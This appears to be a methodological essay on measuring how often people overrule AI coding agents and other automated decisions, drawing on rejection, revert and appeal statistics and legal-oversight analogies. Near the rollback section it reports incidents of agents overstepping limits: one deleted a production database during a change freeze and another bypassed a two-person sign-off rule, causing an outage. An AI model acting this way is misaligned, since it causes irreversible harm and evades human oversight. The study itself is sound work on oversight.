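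It is unclear how common these questions are. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, however, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The SWE-chat figure appears to count uses of a special question tool, so it may miss questions that Claude asks in ordinary text. The SWE-chat users are also a small group of early adopters.

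### Three per cent of prompts, 39% of plans

In August 2026, Anthropic published rejection rates of 3% for permission prompts and 39% for plans. It interprets the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan and a prompt are very different units, and this difference alone could produce a large gap.

Suppose a user has a probability q of rejecting each prompt, and that each decision is independent of the others. The probability of at least one rejection among n prompts is then

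1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.03 and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, so a user who rejects 3% of prompts would reject at least one in about 78% of 50-prompt sessions. If such a session also included one plan with a 39% chance of rejection, the user would be about twice as likely to reject at least one prompt as to reject the plan.

The same formula applies to the choices within a plan. If each plan contains 16 choices, and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each choice and rejects the plan after any objection, they will reject about 39% of plans. Real plans aren't this simple, but the example shows that a user could be equally strict about every choice and still produce both of Anthropic's figures. Finding out whether people read plans more carefully would require comparing how often they catch the same fault in a plan and in a prompt.

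The independence assumption also matters because rejections probably cluster. Some users are stricter than others, and an agent that has gone wrong may propose several bad commands in a row. Suppose that users reject 15% of prompts in one session out of five, and none in the other four. The rate is still 3% of prompts, but only about 20% of 50-prompt sessions now contain a rejection, instead of 78%. An analyst who wants a rate per session therefore has to count sessions rather than calculate it from the rate per prompt. A 50-prompt session would also be fairly long. Anthropic reports about four turns in a typical session and around ten actions per turn, and many of those actions, such as reading a file, need no permission.

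Plan rejections are also hard to interpret because users often revise plans. Someone who asks for changes twice and accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three, even though they and the agent ended up agreeing. If every task ended with an accepted plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 0.64 rejected versions for each accepted one (0.39/0.61). Anthropic does not define a rejected plan, so it is unclear whether a request for changes counts. It also gives no sample size or time period for either figure.

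The rejection rate for prompts may have changed over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published when that mode was new, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, which implies that they rejected 7%. A fall from 7% to 3% could mean that the agent's proposals improved, that users became less attentive, or that the prompts were about different things.

### One log, six rates

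The same behaviour can produce very different rates depending on the total used, as this invented example shows. A team of ten developers uses a coding agent for 100 sessions, which contain 400 turns and 4,000 actions. The agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and the developers refuse 30 times. Only 50 of the requests concern anything consequential, such as deleting data or changing a live website, and the developers refuse 20 of those.

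| Total | Count | With a refusal | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4,000 | 30 | 0.75% | How much of what the agent tried did people refuse? |
| Prompts | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | How often did people refuse when asked? |
| Turns | 400 | 24 | 6% | How often did a request lead to a refusal? |
| Sessions | 100 | 18 | 18% | How many pieces of work involved a refusal? |
| Consequential prompts | 50 | 20 | 40% | How often did people refuse when much was at stake? |
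| Developers | 10 | 6 | 60% | How many people ever refused? |

All six rates are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. For example, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses turns to measure how long agents run but analyses supervision by session, because its productivity measures fit sessions better. Someone who wants to know whether reviewers stop bad choices should usually start by dividing by the number of choices reviewers saw. A rate based on all actions depends on both how strict the reviewers were and what share of actions reached them.

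The choice of total can reverse a trend. Anthropic found that each message from a novice set off about five actions, and each message from an expert about twelve. If the users who interrupted 5% of turns had five-action turns, they interrupted about once per 100 actions. If those who interrupted 9% had twelve-action turns, they interrupted 0.75 times per 100 actions. The interruption rate would rise with experience when measured per turn but fall when measured per action. This is only an illustration, because it combines a study that measured experience by the number of past sessions with one that judged expertise at the particular task.

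Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a block by the auto mode classifier. That figure is not comparable with the 3% of prompts, because it counts sessions and because a program did the blocking.

### Routine actions and high stakes

In the invented log, the rate for all prompts is only 3% because 950 of them are routine, and the developers refuse 10 of those. The rate therefore depends on how often the agent asks for approval. If a new version splits each routine command into two and asks about both, there will be 1,900 routine prompts, and the same 30 refusals will give a rate of 1.5%, although the developers are no more lenient about anything important. If the team instead changes its settings so that routine commands need no approval, the rate rises to 40% without anyone becoming stricter.

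The simplest remedy is to report routine and consequential prompts separately. An analyst should define the two classes by what an action could do, before looking at the refusals. Calling a prompt consequential because somebody refused it would automatically raise the refusal rate for consequential prompts.

The rules in Anthropic's auto mode are a possible starting point. They let the agent read and search files freely, since this changes nothing. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which a user can review and undo with version control. A classifier examines the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic has also used a finer scale of harm, from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible local action, 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company.

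Someone who needs a single number can weight each decision by its stakes. If wᵢ is the weight of decision i, and oᵢ is 1 if a person overrode it and 0 otherwise, the weighted override rate is

Σwᵢoᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Suppose a routine prompt has a weight of 1 and a consequential one a weight of 20. The weighted rate in the invented log is then (10 + 20 × 20) / (950 + 20 × 50), or 21%. With a weight of 5 for consequential prompts it is 9%, and with a weight of 100 it is 34%. The weights affect the result nearly as much as the refusals do, so a reader needs to see them, along with the unweighted rate for each class.

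Some consequential choices never appear as a prompt of their own. For example, an agent may pick the wrong database structure inside an ordinary file edit. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Such a list could provide a total that reflects discretion better than a count of prompts, provided that people check a sample of the model's judgements.

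Developers also differ in how much autonomy they give agents. When Wu and colleagues asked developers about this for 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2.1%. A rate that pools everyone's prompts can therefore depend heavily on who uses the agent most, and give a poor idea of how most of the team supervises it. In the invented team, suppose one developer received half of the 1,000 prompts and refused 25 of them, or 5%. The other nine shared the remaining 500 prompts equally and refused five, or 1%. The pooled rate is 3%, but the average of the ten developers' own rates is 1.4%.

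### Other agents and other kinds of work

Most of the rates above describe Claude Code. SWE-chat includes sessions with eight widely used agents, but Baumann and colleagues limited their figures on interruptions and pushback to Claude Code to compare them with Anthropic's. Their 4.5% of turns is close to the 5% Anthropic reports for new users. The dataset leaves out sessions in which the user threw away all the agent's work, because those logs never reach the public repository. Users may have been least satisfied in those sessions.

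The survey by Wu and colleagues covers more products. Of its respondents, 79% used Claude Code, 59% used GitHub Copilot's agent mode and 50% used OpenAI's Codex, and most used several. But its figures on reasons for intervening are percentages of developers, while Anthropic's table gives percentages of interruptions, so the 65% of developers who step in over a misunderstood task and the 32% of interruptions that supply context or corrections do not contradict each other. The survey counts a developer who stepped in once over a misunderstood task the same as one who does so every day.

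The February study covers work outside coding, but it measures how often people are involved, not how often they overrule an agent. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. The rest were in areas such as customer service, sales and finance, none of which made up more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones.

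These figures probably overstate human involvement, because when Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, it found that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. They also don't measure what the person did. A clerk who approves every e-mail that a customer service agent drafts is involved in all of them, whether the clerk rewrites half or changes nothing. The coding figures are also not a good guide to what that clerk would do, because a developer can often run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal or medical judgement may take as much expertise as making it.

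## Counting edits and rollbacks after the agent's work is accepted

A developer who approves a faulty change without reading it may still find the fault a week later, when a customer complains or a test fails. Undoing the change then also counts as an override, and it does not depend on how carefully anybody read the proposal. Later reversals therefore give a second measure of how much of an agent's work people overrule. The two measures are only partly independent, because the same people often make both judgements and may overlook the same kind of fault twice.

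Later reversals also reveal serious faults that the first review missed. Suppose developers review all of an agent's proposals, reject 30 because of serious faults, and later find equally serious faults in 20 that they accepted. The first review caught 30 of the 50 proposals known to be faulty, or 60%, and a smaller share if other faulty proposals remain undiscovered.

### Merge, revert and survival rates

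Software projects are a good place to look for reversals because version control records every change. A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change put up for review. Merging the pull request adds the change to the project's main code.

The merge rate is the share of submitted pull requests that are merged. The revert rate is the share of merged pull requests that somebody formally undoes within a stated time, usually with a new change that restores the old code. The survival rate is the share of the agent's lines that are still unchanged after a stated time.

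A strict reviewer lowers the merge rate and may also lower the revert rate, since fewer faulty changes get through. A low revert rate is therefore weak evidence of a good agent unless we also know how many proposals reviewers rejected.

### How often people merge agents' proposals

Much of the recent evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) counts 932,791 pull requests in it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives merge rates for 33,596 agent pull requests. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) gives later merge rates and also covers Google's agent Jules. It separates pull requests with a line crediting a co-author from those without one, and the table below combines the two groups.

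| Agent | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 83% |
| Cursor | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 65% |
| Devin | 54% | 55% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 51% |
| Google Jules | not covered | 58% |

A pooled rate mostly reflects the agent that submitted the most pull requests. In the first set of figures, the rate for all agents together is 71%, but Codex submitted almost two-thirds of the pull requests. Without Codex, the rate is 51%.

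The ranking of agents is not stable either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares the odds of merging, meaning the chance that a pull request is merged divided by the chance that it is not. Claude's odds were 3.6 times Copilot's and 7.1 times Devin's. They were 1.9 times those of Codex, the leader in the table, though that gap could be due to chance. Teams may give different agents different work, and the kind of work affects the merge rate. In the 33,596 pull requests, people merged 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements, the lowest rates of any kind of task.

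Pull requests often go unmerged for reasons other than the agent's choices. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that Peralta and colleagues found clear agent failure in only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests they studied. Another common reason for rejection is that a different pull request has already solved the problem. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a 46% rejection rate for agents' bug fixes and includes cases in which the agent produced no code.

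*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists seven reasons for rejection that appeared for agents' pull requests but not for people's. Reviewers rejected 1.5% for being too large, and 0.2% because they had no confidence in AI-generated code. A reviewer who gives the latter reason may not have found anything wrong with the change.

Merging is also poor evidence that a person examined the change. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people and AI produced together received no review or comment from anyone else. Among agents' pull requests that do get reviewed, 58% are reviewed only by other agents, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which is based on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests, concludes that outcomes alone don't separate an agent's ability from a project's way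 of working.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

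| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. But the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, an increase of two-thirds. Reviewers may have rejected more work, or developers may have started more work that they later abandoned.

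The steady revert share is evidence against a large, sudden rise in faults serious enough for people to undo the changes quickly. It is much weaker evidence that review still worked as well as before. The rate of justified reverts is the share of merged changes that are departures, multiplied by the chance that somebody finds and reverts a departure within the period studied. If 2% of merged changes are departures and people revert half of them, the rate is 1%. If thinner review lets the share of departures rise to 4%, and busier developers revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%. The rate would also stay at 1% if the agents had become so reliable that less review was needed to keep departures at 2%, and people still reverted half of them.

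Pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This means people were less likely to use AI for reverts than for other changes. It doesn't show how often somebody later undid the AI's own changes.

He and colleagues also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-authored changes. In the 7 or 14 days after such a change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (the project's store of code). They call this result only suggestive because they could not see whether the fix touched the same files. The test also leaves out fixes by the author's colleagues.

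### Measuring edits

People can also accept an agent's work and then change it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) treats a pull request as accepted without revision if it contains a single commit, which is one saved set of changes. Most pull requests by agents and by people met this test, and the rest typically had two revising commits. Revising commits may come from the agent, so researchers need to check who made them before counting them as human edits.

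The simplest measure of an edit is its size, such as the share of the agent's lines that somebody changes or deletes. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code agents wrote reached a user's commit. Agents rewrote about 8% themselves, typically after the user had objected, and users left out about 30%. Users rewrote most of the small remainder. An earlier release of the data put the share that reached a commit at 44%, which *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) still quotes. Where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, 65% of the agent's code reached a commit, compared with 56% where user and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure may reflect either better work or less scrutiny.

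Tracking lines after they are merged is harder because lines move. Rahman and colleagues tested a method that checks whatever is at the line's original number. When it reported a change, it was right only 36% of the time. Often, when it was wrong, the line had moved or its file had been renamed. A method that tracked the line itself was right 99% of the time when it reported a change.

A few huge changes can also dominate a count of lines. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, and hardly any of those lines changed later. Devin's lines appeared slightly less likely than human lines to change at any given moment when that pull request was included, and about 40% more likely when it was excluded, though neither difference was statistically significant. Giving each pull request the same weight prevents this, but then a one-line fix counts as much as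 a new program.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting the word "not" from an agent's draft e-mail to a customer may reverse its meaning, while rephrasing every sentence may leave the meaning unchanged. In the code that Rahman and colleagues followed, 19% of changes to a line's content altered only the spacing. They therefore also compared syntax trees, which represent a program as nested building blocks. Renaming a variable doesn't change the tree's shape, but adding a condition does. In one project, a commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, and only 17 of those changes were structural.

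An edit can change what code does without changing its structure. One of the paper's examples of a non-structural edit multiplies a price by 0.8 where the original code used 0.9. The syntax tree keeps its shape, but the customer's discount doubles from 10% to 20%. To count changes of meaning, an analyst can run the old and new versions on the same inputs or ask people to judge a sample of edits.

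### Telling corrections from continued work

Later edits, like the messages users send during a session, may reflect new wishes rather than objections. For example, a developer who adds a payment method to a checkout page the agent built edits the agent's code without finding fault with it.

Researchers usually infer the purpose of an edit from the developer's commit message. The simplest way is to search for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules and three language models with one person's labels for 618 commits. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models 0.69 to 0.71, while two people agreed with each other at 0.68. For example, the keyword rules mistook the commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines for the repair of a defect because its message begins with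 "fix".

After adjusting for the models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code fixed a defect, about the same share as for human code. Over at least five months of follow-up, around 20% of the lines by agents other than Devin changed. If a quarter of those changes were fixes, people or agents corrected about 5% of the lines. This figure is rough because commits differ greatly in size.

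An edit soon after a merge may not be a correction. Devin typically returned to its own code within three days. In a sample of 20 such returns, 14 belonged to the original piece of work, such as the next part of the same feature.

### Follow-up that ends too early

A revert rate needs a time limit, and a short one misses faults that take time to appear. In an invented example, a team merges 1,000 of an agent's changes and follows all of them for 180 days.

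| Days since merging | Reverted so far | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 90 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 120 | 26 | 2.6% |
| 150 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 180 | 30 | 3.0% |

A team that stopped counting after 30 days would report 1%, a third of the later figure, even though the agent's work and the first review are the same in both cases.

Often some changes are too recent to have been followed for the full period. Dividing all reverts by all merged changes then gives too low a rate. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this by using each change only for as long as somebody has observed it. At each time tᵢ when reverts occur, let dᵢ be the number of reverts and nᵢ the number of changes still standing and under observation just before. The estimated share still standing at time t is

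S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all tᵢ up to t,

and the revert rate is 1 − S(t). Suppose people revert 10 of 1,000 changes within 30 days. Of the 990 that remain, 490 are too recent to follow any longer, and people revert 5 of the other 500 by day 60. The 60-day rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2.0%, whereas dividing 15 by 1,000 gives 1.5%.

Growth in output causes a similar error when a team divides each month's reverts by that month's merges. If reverts follow the pattern in the table and output is steady, the result is 3%. If merges grow by 10% a month, it drops to about 2.6%, because many of the reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer merges. He and colleagues acknowledge that growth diluted their revert shares in this way.

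The choice of time limit can even reverse a comparison. Rahman and colleagues found that 9.6% of human lines had changed thirty days after merging, compared with 11.8% of Devin's and 11.2% of other agents'. By the end of the study, 25.0% of human lines had changed, compared with 21.5% of Devin's and 20.1% of other agents'. The overall differences were not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Their earlier study of the same code, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that agents' lines lasted longer than human ones in the same projects, but only when each pull request had equal weight.

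### Faults that leave no revert behind

Developers often repair a fault with a later change and leave the rest of the original in place. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days, looking for such repairs. For 22.9% of the pull requests, they found a later bug fix that edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then checked whether each fix repaired the specific change the agent had made, and verified such a fix for only 4.5% of the pull requests. Matching files alone would therefore have overstated the rate about fivefold. The search would also have missed repairs made entirely in other files.

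Codex, whose pull requests had the highest merge rate in the table above, also had the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code come from few pull requests. Codex's results are a reason not to treat a high merge rate as a sign of quality, but they don't prove that reviewers were too lenient with it, because the projects differed. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

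The agent that had made the original change opened 70% of these fixes, and people opened 27%. A fix opened by the agent was a human override if a person noticed the fault and told the agent to repair it, but not if the agent noticed the fault itself. The record of who opened the pull request doesn't show which happened, so it is unclear how many of the fixes were overrides.

Other faults are never repaired. Nobody may notice that an agent's report uses the wrong exchange rate, or a developer may notice a clumsy piece of code and decide that replacing it isn't worth an afternoon's work. Undoing a change tends to take more work as other code comes to depend on it, so reverts can become rarer with time even if the remaining faults are just as serious. A team may also revert a good change to get a release out on time, so it helps to record the reason for each revert.

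Some actions cannot be undone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents involving AI agents and people. In one, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. In another, Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, which customers could not get back even if engineers restored the service.

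Nobody can roll back an irreversible action, so a rollback count does not distinguish it from an action that everybody was happy with. Analysts should therefore exclude irreversible actions from the denominator of the rollback rate and report them separately. For a sample of these actions, they can give the principal the full facts and ask whether the principal would have accepted the action.

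## Finding out which decisions ever reach a reviewer

An override rate depends on which decisions reach someone who can overrule them. Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions in a year. Applicants appeal 50 of them, and a tribunal reverses 40. The tribunal has reversed 80% of the appealed decisions but only 4% of all decisions. Neither percentage measures the share it would have reversed if it had examined every decision. That share could be as low as 4%, if the 950 decisions nobody appealed were all sound, or as high as 99%, if they were all wrong.

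Researchers call this problem "selection", because the decisions a reviewer sees may differ from the rest. Perhaps applicants appeal only when they have a strong case, and most of the 950 decisions were sound. Or perhaps many people with strong cases don't know they can appeal.

Selection also affects the standing rate, 1 − r × s. When r is the share of all decisions that a human reviews, the formula is reliable only if departures reach a reviewer as often as other decisions do. Suppose the office made 100 departures, and the tribunal reviewed 40 of them and reversed all 40. With r = 5% and s = 100%, the formula gives a standing rate of 95%, but 60 departures survived, so the true rate is 60%. Where people choose what to send for review, r has to be the share of departures that are reviewed, which here is 40%.

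### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled Americans, as an alternative to the government's Medicare coverage. Before a patient gets costly care such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy, the insurer usually has to agree that the patient needs it, which is called prior authorization. If the insurer refuses, the patient can appeal to the insurer.

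The newest figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an American health policy organisation's analysis of data that insurers must send to the government. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those in full or in part. Insurers therefore overturned about 380,000 refusals, which is 9.3% of all refusals and 0.7% of all decisions. Critics and insurers can quote very different overturn rates, both correct, depending on whether they count only appealed refusals or all decisions.

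Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals, but the trend in appeals suggests that many of them would have been overturned too. In 2019 patients appealed only 7.5% of refusals. If they had been appealing the strongest cases first, the additional appeals since then should have succeeded less often, but the success rate stayed above 80% every year. However, the rate may also have stayed high because insurers changed what they refuse.

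An overturned refusal was not necessarily a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, in which case the insurer reversed its decision because it had new information.

The appeal rate alone is a poor guide to how many good cases are never appealed. In the government's own Medicare programme in 2022, patients appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals, but they appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 63.9%. We would expect this if few people appeal and those who do have strong cases. But among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, 51.0%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle many disagreements before anyone makes a formal request.

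A refusal rate also depends on how many requests are made. UnitedHealth and Elevance both refused about 13 requests per 100 members, but Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0. Elevance therefore refused only 4.2% of requests and UnitedHealth 12.8%, which makes Elevance look three times as lenient. Requests for routine care can lower a refusal rate just as routine permission prompts do.

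Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. A patient has no reason to appeal when an insurer approves an unnecessary scan, so an insurer could approve thousands of unnecessary scans without any reversals.

### Why the cases judges decide are unusual

In 1984 the scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes which end in a judgment differ systematically from those that don't. Both sides can save money by settling, and if they expect the same result, they can agree on a payment close to it. They go on to judgment mainly when each is optimistic about winning.

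In a simple version of this reasoning, a is the claimant's estimate of the chance that the claimant wins, b is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, J is the sum in dispute, and C is what the two sides together would save by settling. They go to court only if

(a − b) × J > C.

If $100,000 is in dispute and settling would save $30,000, a case goes to judgment only when the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. A gap that wide is unlikely when one side is obviously right, so the cases that reach judgment tend to be close. If both sides have the same amount to lose, claimants win about half of them. If the law then changes in favour of defendants, claimants drop the claims that used to be close, because they are now hopeless, and judges start to see claims that used to be safe but are now close. The win rate may hardly move,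 even though defendants have much more freedom.

Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, objects that this describes private disputes better than lawsuits against government agencies. American agencies issue only about 75 major rules a year. A company that stands to lose $100 million under one may sue even with a 1% chance of winning, because that chance is worth $1 million and a suit may well cost less. The agency seldom withdraws a finished rule to avoid a lawsuit. Judges therefore see one-sided cases as well as close ones.

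Stiglitz assumes that opponents challenge about 80% of agencies' important decisions on what a statute means, which he calls a reasonable guess. The figure comes from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, who reported in 1985 that 80% of his agency's rules over ten years had ended in litigation. But the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024), at New York University's law school, examined all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to 2023 and found that most never faced a court challenge. Part of the difference is that Stiglitz does not want to count the many rules that raise no serious question about a statute. Those rules still belong in the total for anyone measuring how often courts overturn rules.

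One can allow for the missing cases, as Stiglitz does, by assuming first that agencies would have lost them all and then that they would have won them all. Suppose agencies win 60% of the cases that judges decide. If 80% of the relevant decisions reach a judge, the overall win rate is between 48% and 68%. If only 40% do, it is between 24% and 84%.

Priest and Klein's argument applies only when both sides can estimate the result and bargain over it. Medicare patients mostly don't bargain with their insurers, and their success rate is far from half. A user doesn't bargain with a coding agent either. Settings and habits mostly determine which of the agent's choices the user sees.

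### Judges who uphold what they would not have chosen

From 1984 to 2024, American courts reviewed many agency decisions under a rule called Chevron deference. If the statute was clear, the court applied it. If it was ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred another.

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The agencies won 71.4% overall. They won 77.4% when the court applied Chevron, 56.0% when it gave the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved (Skidmore deference), and 38.5% when it decided the question afresh.

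Under Chevron, courts found the statute clear in 30% of cases, and agencies won 39.0% of those and 93.8% of the rest. The higher rate is weak evidence that judges agreed with the agencies, because in those cases the judges only had to find the agency's reading reasonable. A team can produce the same effect by telling its reviewers to approve an agent's code unless it breaks something. Those reviewers will reject much less code than reviewers who ask whether they would have written it that way, even if both groups think equally well of the code.

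The agency may also respond to the rule. In a model by Stiglitz, an agency chooses how boldly to read a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge has a limit to the boldness they think right. If these limits are spread evenly over the scale, a reading x is acceptable to a share 1 − x of the judges. Deference makes every judge tolerate a bit more, d, so the agency wins with probability 1 − x + d. It likes bold readings but gains nothing from one that a court strikes down, so it chooses x to maximise

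x(1 − x + d),

which gives x = (1 + d)/2. The table works this out for d = 0.2.

| Situation | Boldness of the reading | Judges who think it right | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deference | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Deference begins, reading unchanged | 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| Agency adapts to deference | 0.6 | 40% | 60% |
| Deference ends, reading unchanged | 0.6 | 40% | 40% |
| Agency adapts again | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

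Once the agency has adapted to deference, it wins more often than before, although fewer judges agree with it. Walker's earlier survey of 128 officials who draft rules found some support for the idea that agencies do adapt, by interpreting statutes more aggressively when they are confident of Chevron deference.

Deference can also discourage lawsuits. Barnett and Walker, who had both litigated such cases, report that companies often don't challenge an agency's interpretation because they expect the court to defer to it. The cases they don't bring are probably the ones the agency was most likely to win, so its win rate in court may fall even though more of its decisions stand.

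In June 2024 the Supreme Court abolished Chevron deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so courts must now find the single best reading of a statute themselves. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reviewed the first six months and found that lower federal courts struck down new rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions in over 60% of cases. Many of those rules would have been vulnerable even without *Loper Bright*. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), a count for an American advocacy group, covers 91 cases from the first 14 months.

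| How the court settled the question | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling already covered it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

The third row is close to the old deference with a different name. If a court decides that Congress meant to leave a choice to the agency, it checks only that the agency stayed within reasonable limits, and the agency nearly always wins.

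The overall rate of 57% is lower than the 71.4% that Barnett and Walker found, and the two sides of the American debate disagree about what that means. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply from an opposing advocacy group, accepts the count but argues that Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers and that courts are now correcting the excess. In the fourth row of the model, the agency similarly loses more because it wrote its rules for more tolerant judges. If so, win rates should recover as agencies write more cautious rules, but fourteen months is too short a time to tell.

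Over a longer period, the formal rule seems to matter less than either side supposes. Stiglitz used language models to classify about 25,000 appeals court decisions and found that agencies won around 60% of the time in each of three periods: before 1937, between 1937 and Chevron, and under Chevron. The result was similar when he compared the same judges before and after each change. He suggests that busy judges tend to side with agencies under any rule, and that judges who feel strongly can avoid deferring, for instance by declaring a statute clear. This may also explain some of the gap between 93.8% and 39.0%, since judges partly chose which cases went into which group. Stiglitz concedes that he can't rule out the other explanation, that deference did help agencies but they offset the advantage by acting more boldly.

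### Inspections and complaints

Whether a reviewer sees a fair sample depends on who starts the review. In another 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways Congress can oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and direct them to the problems voters care about.

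Medicare appeals work like a fire alarm, since a decision reaches a reviewer only when someone appeals it. The committees that vote on the European Commission's draft measures are closer to a patrol, because they see drafts whether or not anybody has complained. A coding agent's permission prompts are also a patrol, but they cover only certain kinds of action. A user who leaves the agent alone and returns when a customer reports a broken page is relying on a fire alarm.

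Alarms such as complaints work badly for errors that nobody minds or notices. Suppose an AI agent decides 1,000 refund claims for a shop. It wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly grants 40. Half of the customers it wrongly refused complain, and a supervisor corrects all 20 decisions. No customer complains about an undeserved refund. The records then contain 20 overrides, all of refusals, so a manager might conclude that the agent is too strict. A supervisor who checked every tenth claim would expect to find about four errors of each kind.

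### Allow-rules and skipped prompts

Users of Claude Code can write allow-rules, which let commands of a certain kind run without a prompt, so fewer of the agent's decisions reach them for review. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By its count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programming languages such as Python. Anthropic considers the programming-language rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network.

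A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

These figures count users and sessions rather than actions, so none of them is a coverage rate. A user whose only rule lets the agent list files still reviews nearly every important action. If every session contained the same number of consequential actions, the bypassed sessions alone would limit coverage to 75%. But users may well bypass prompts for their longest jobs, which would lower coverage further.

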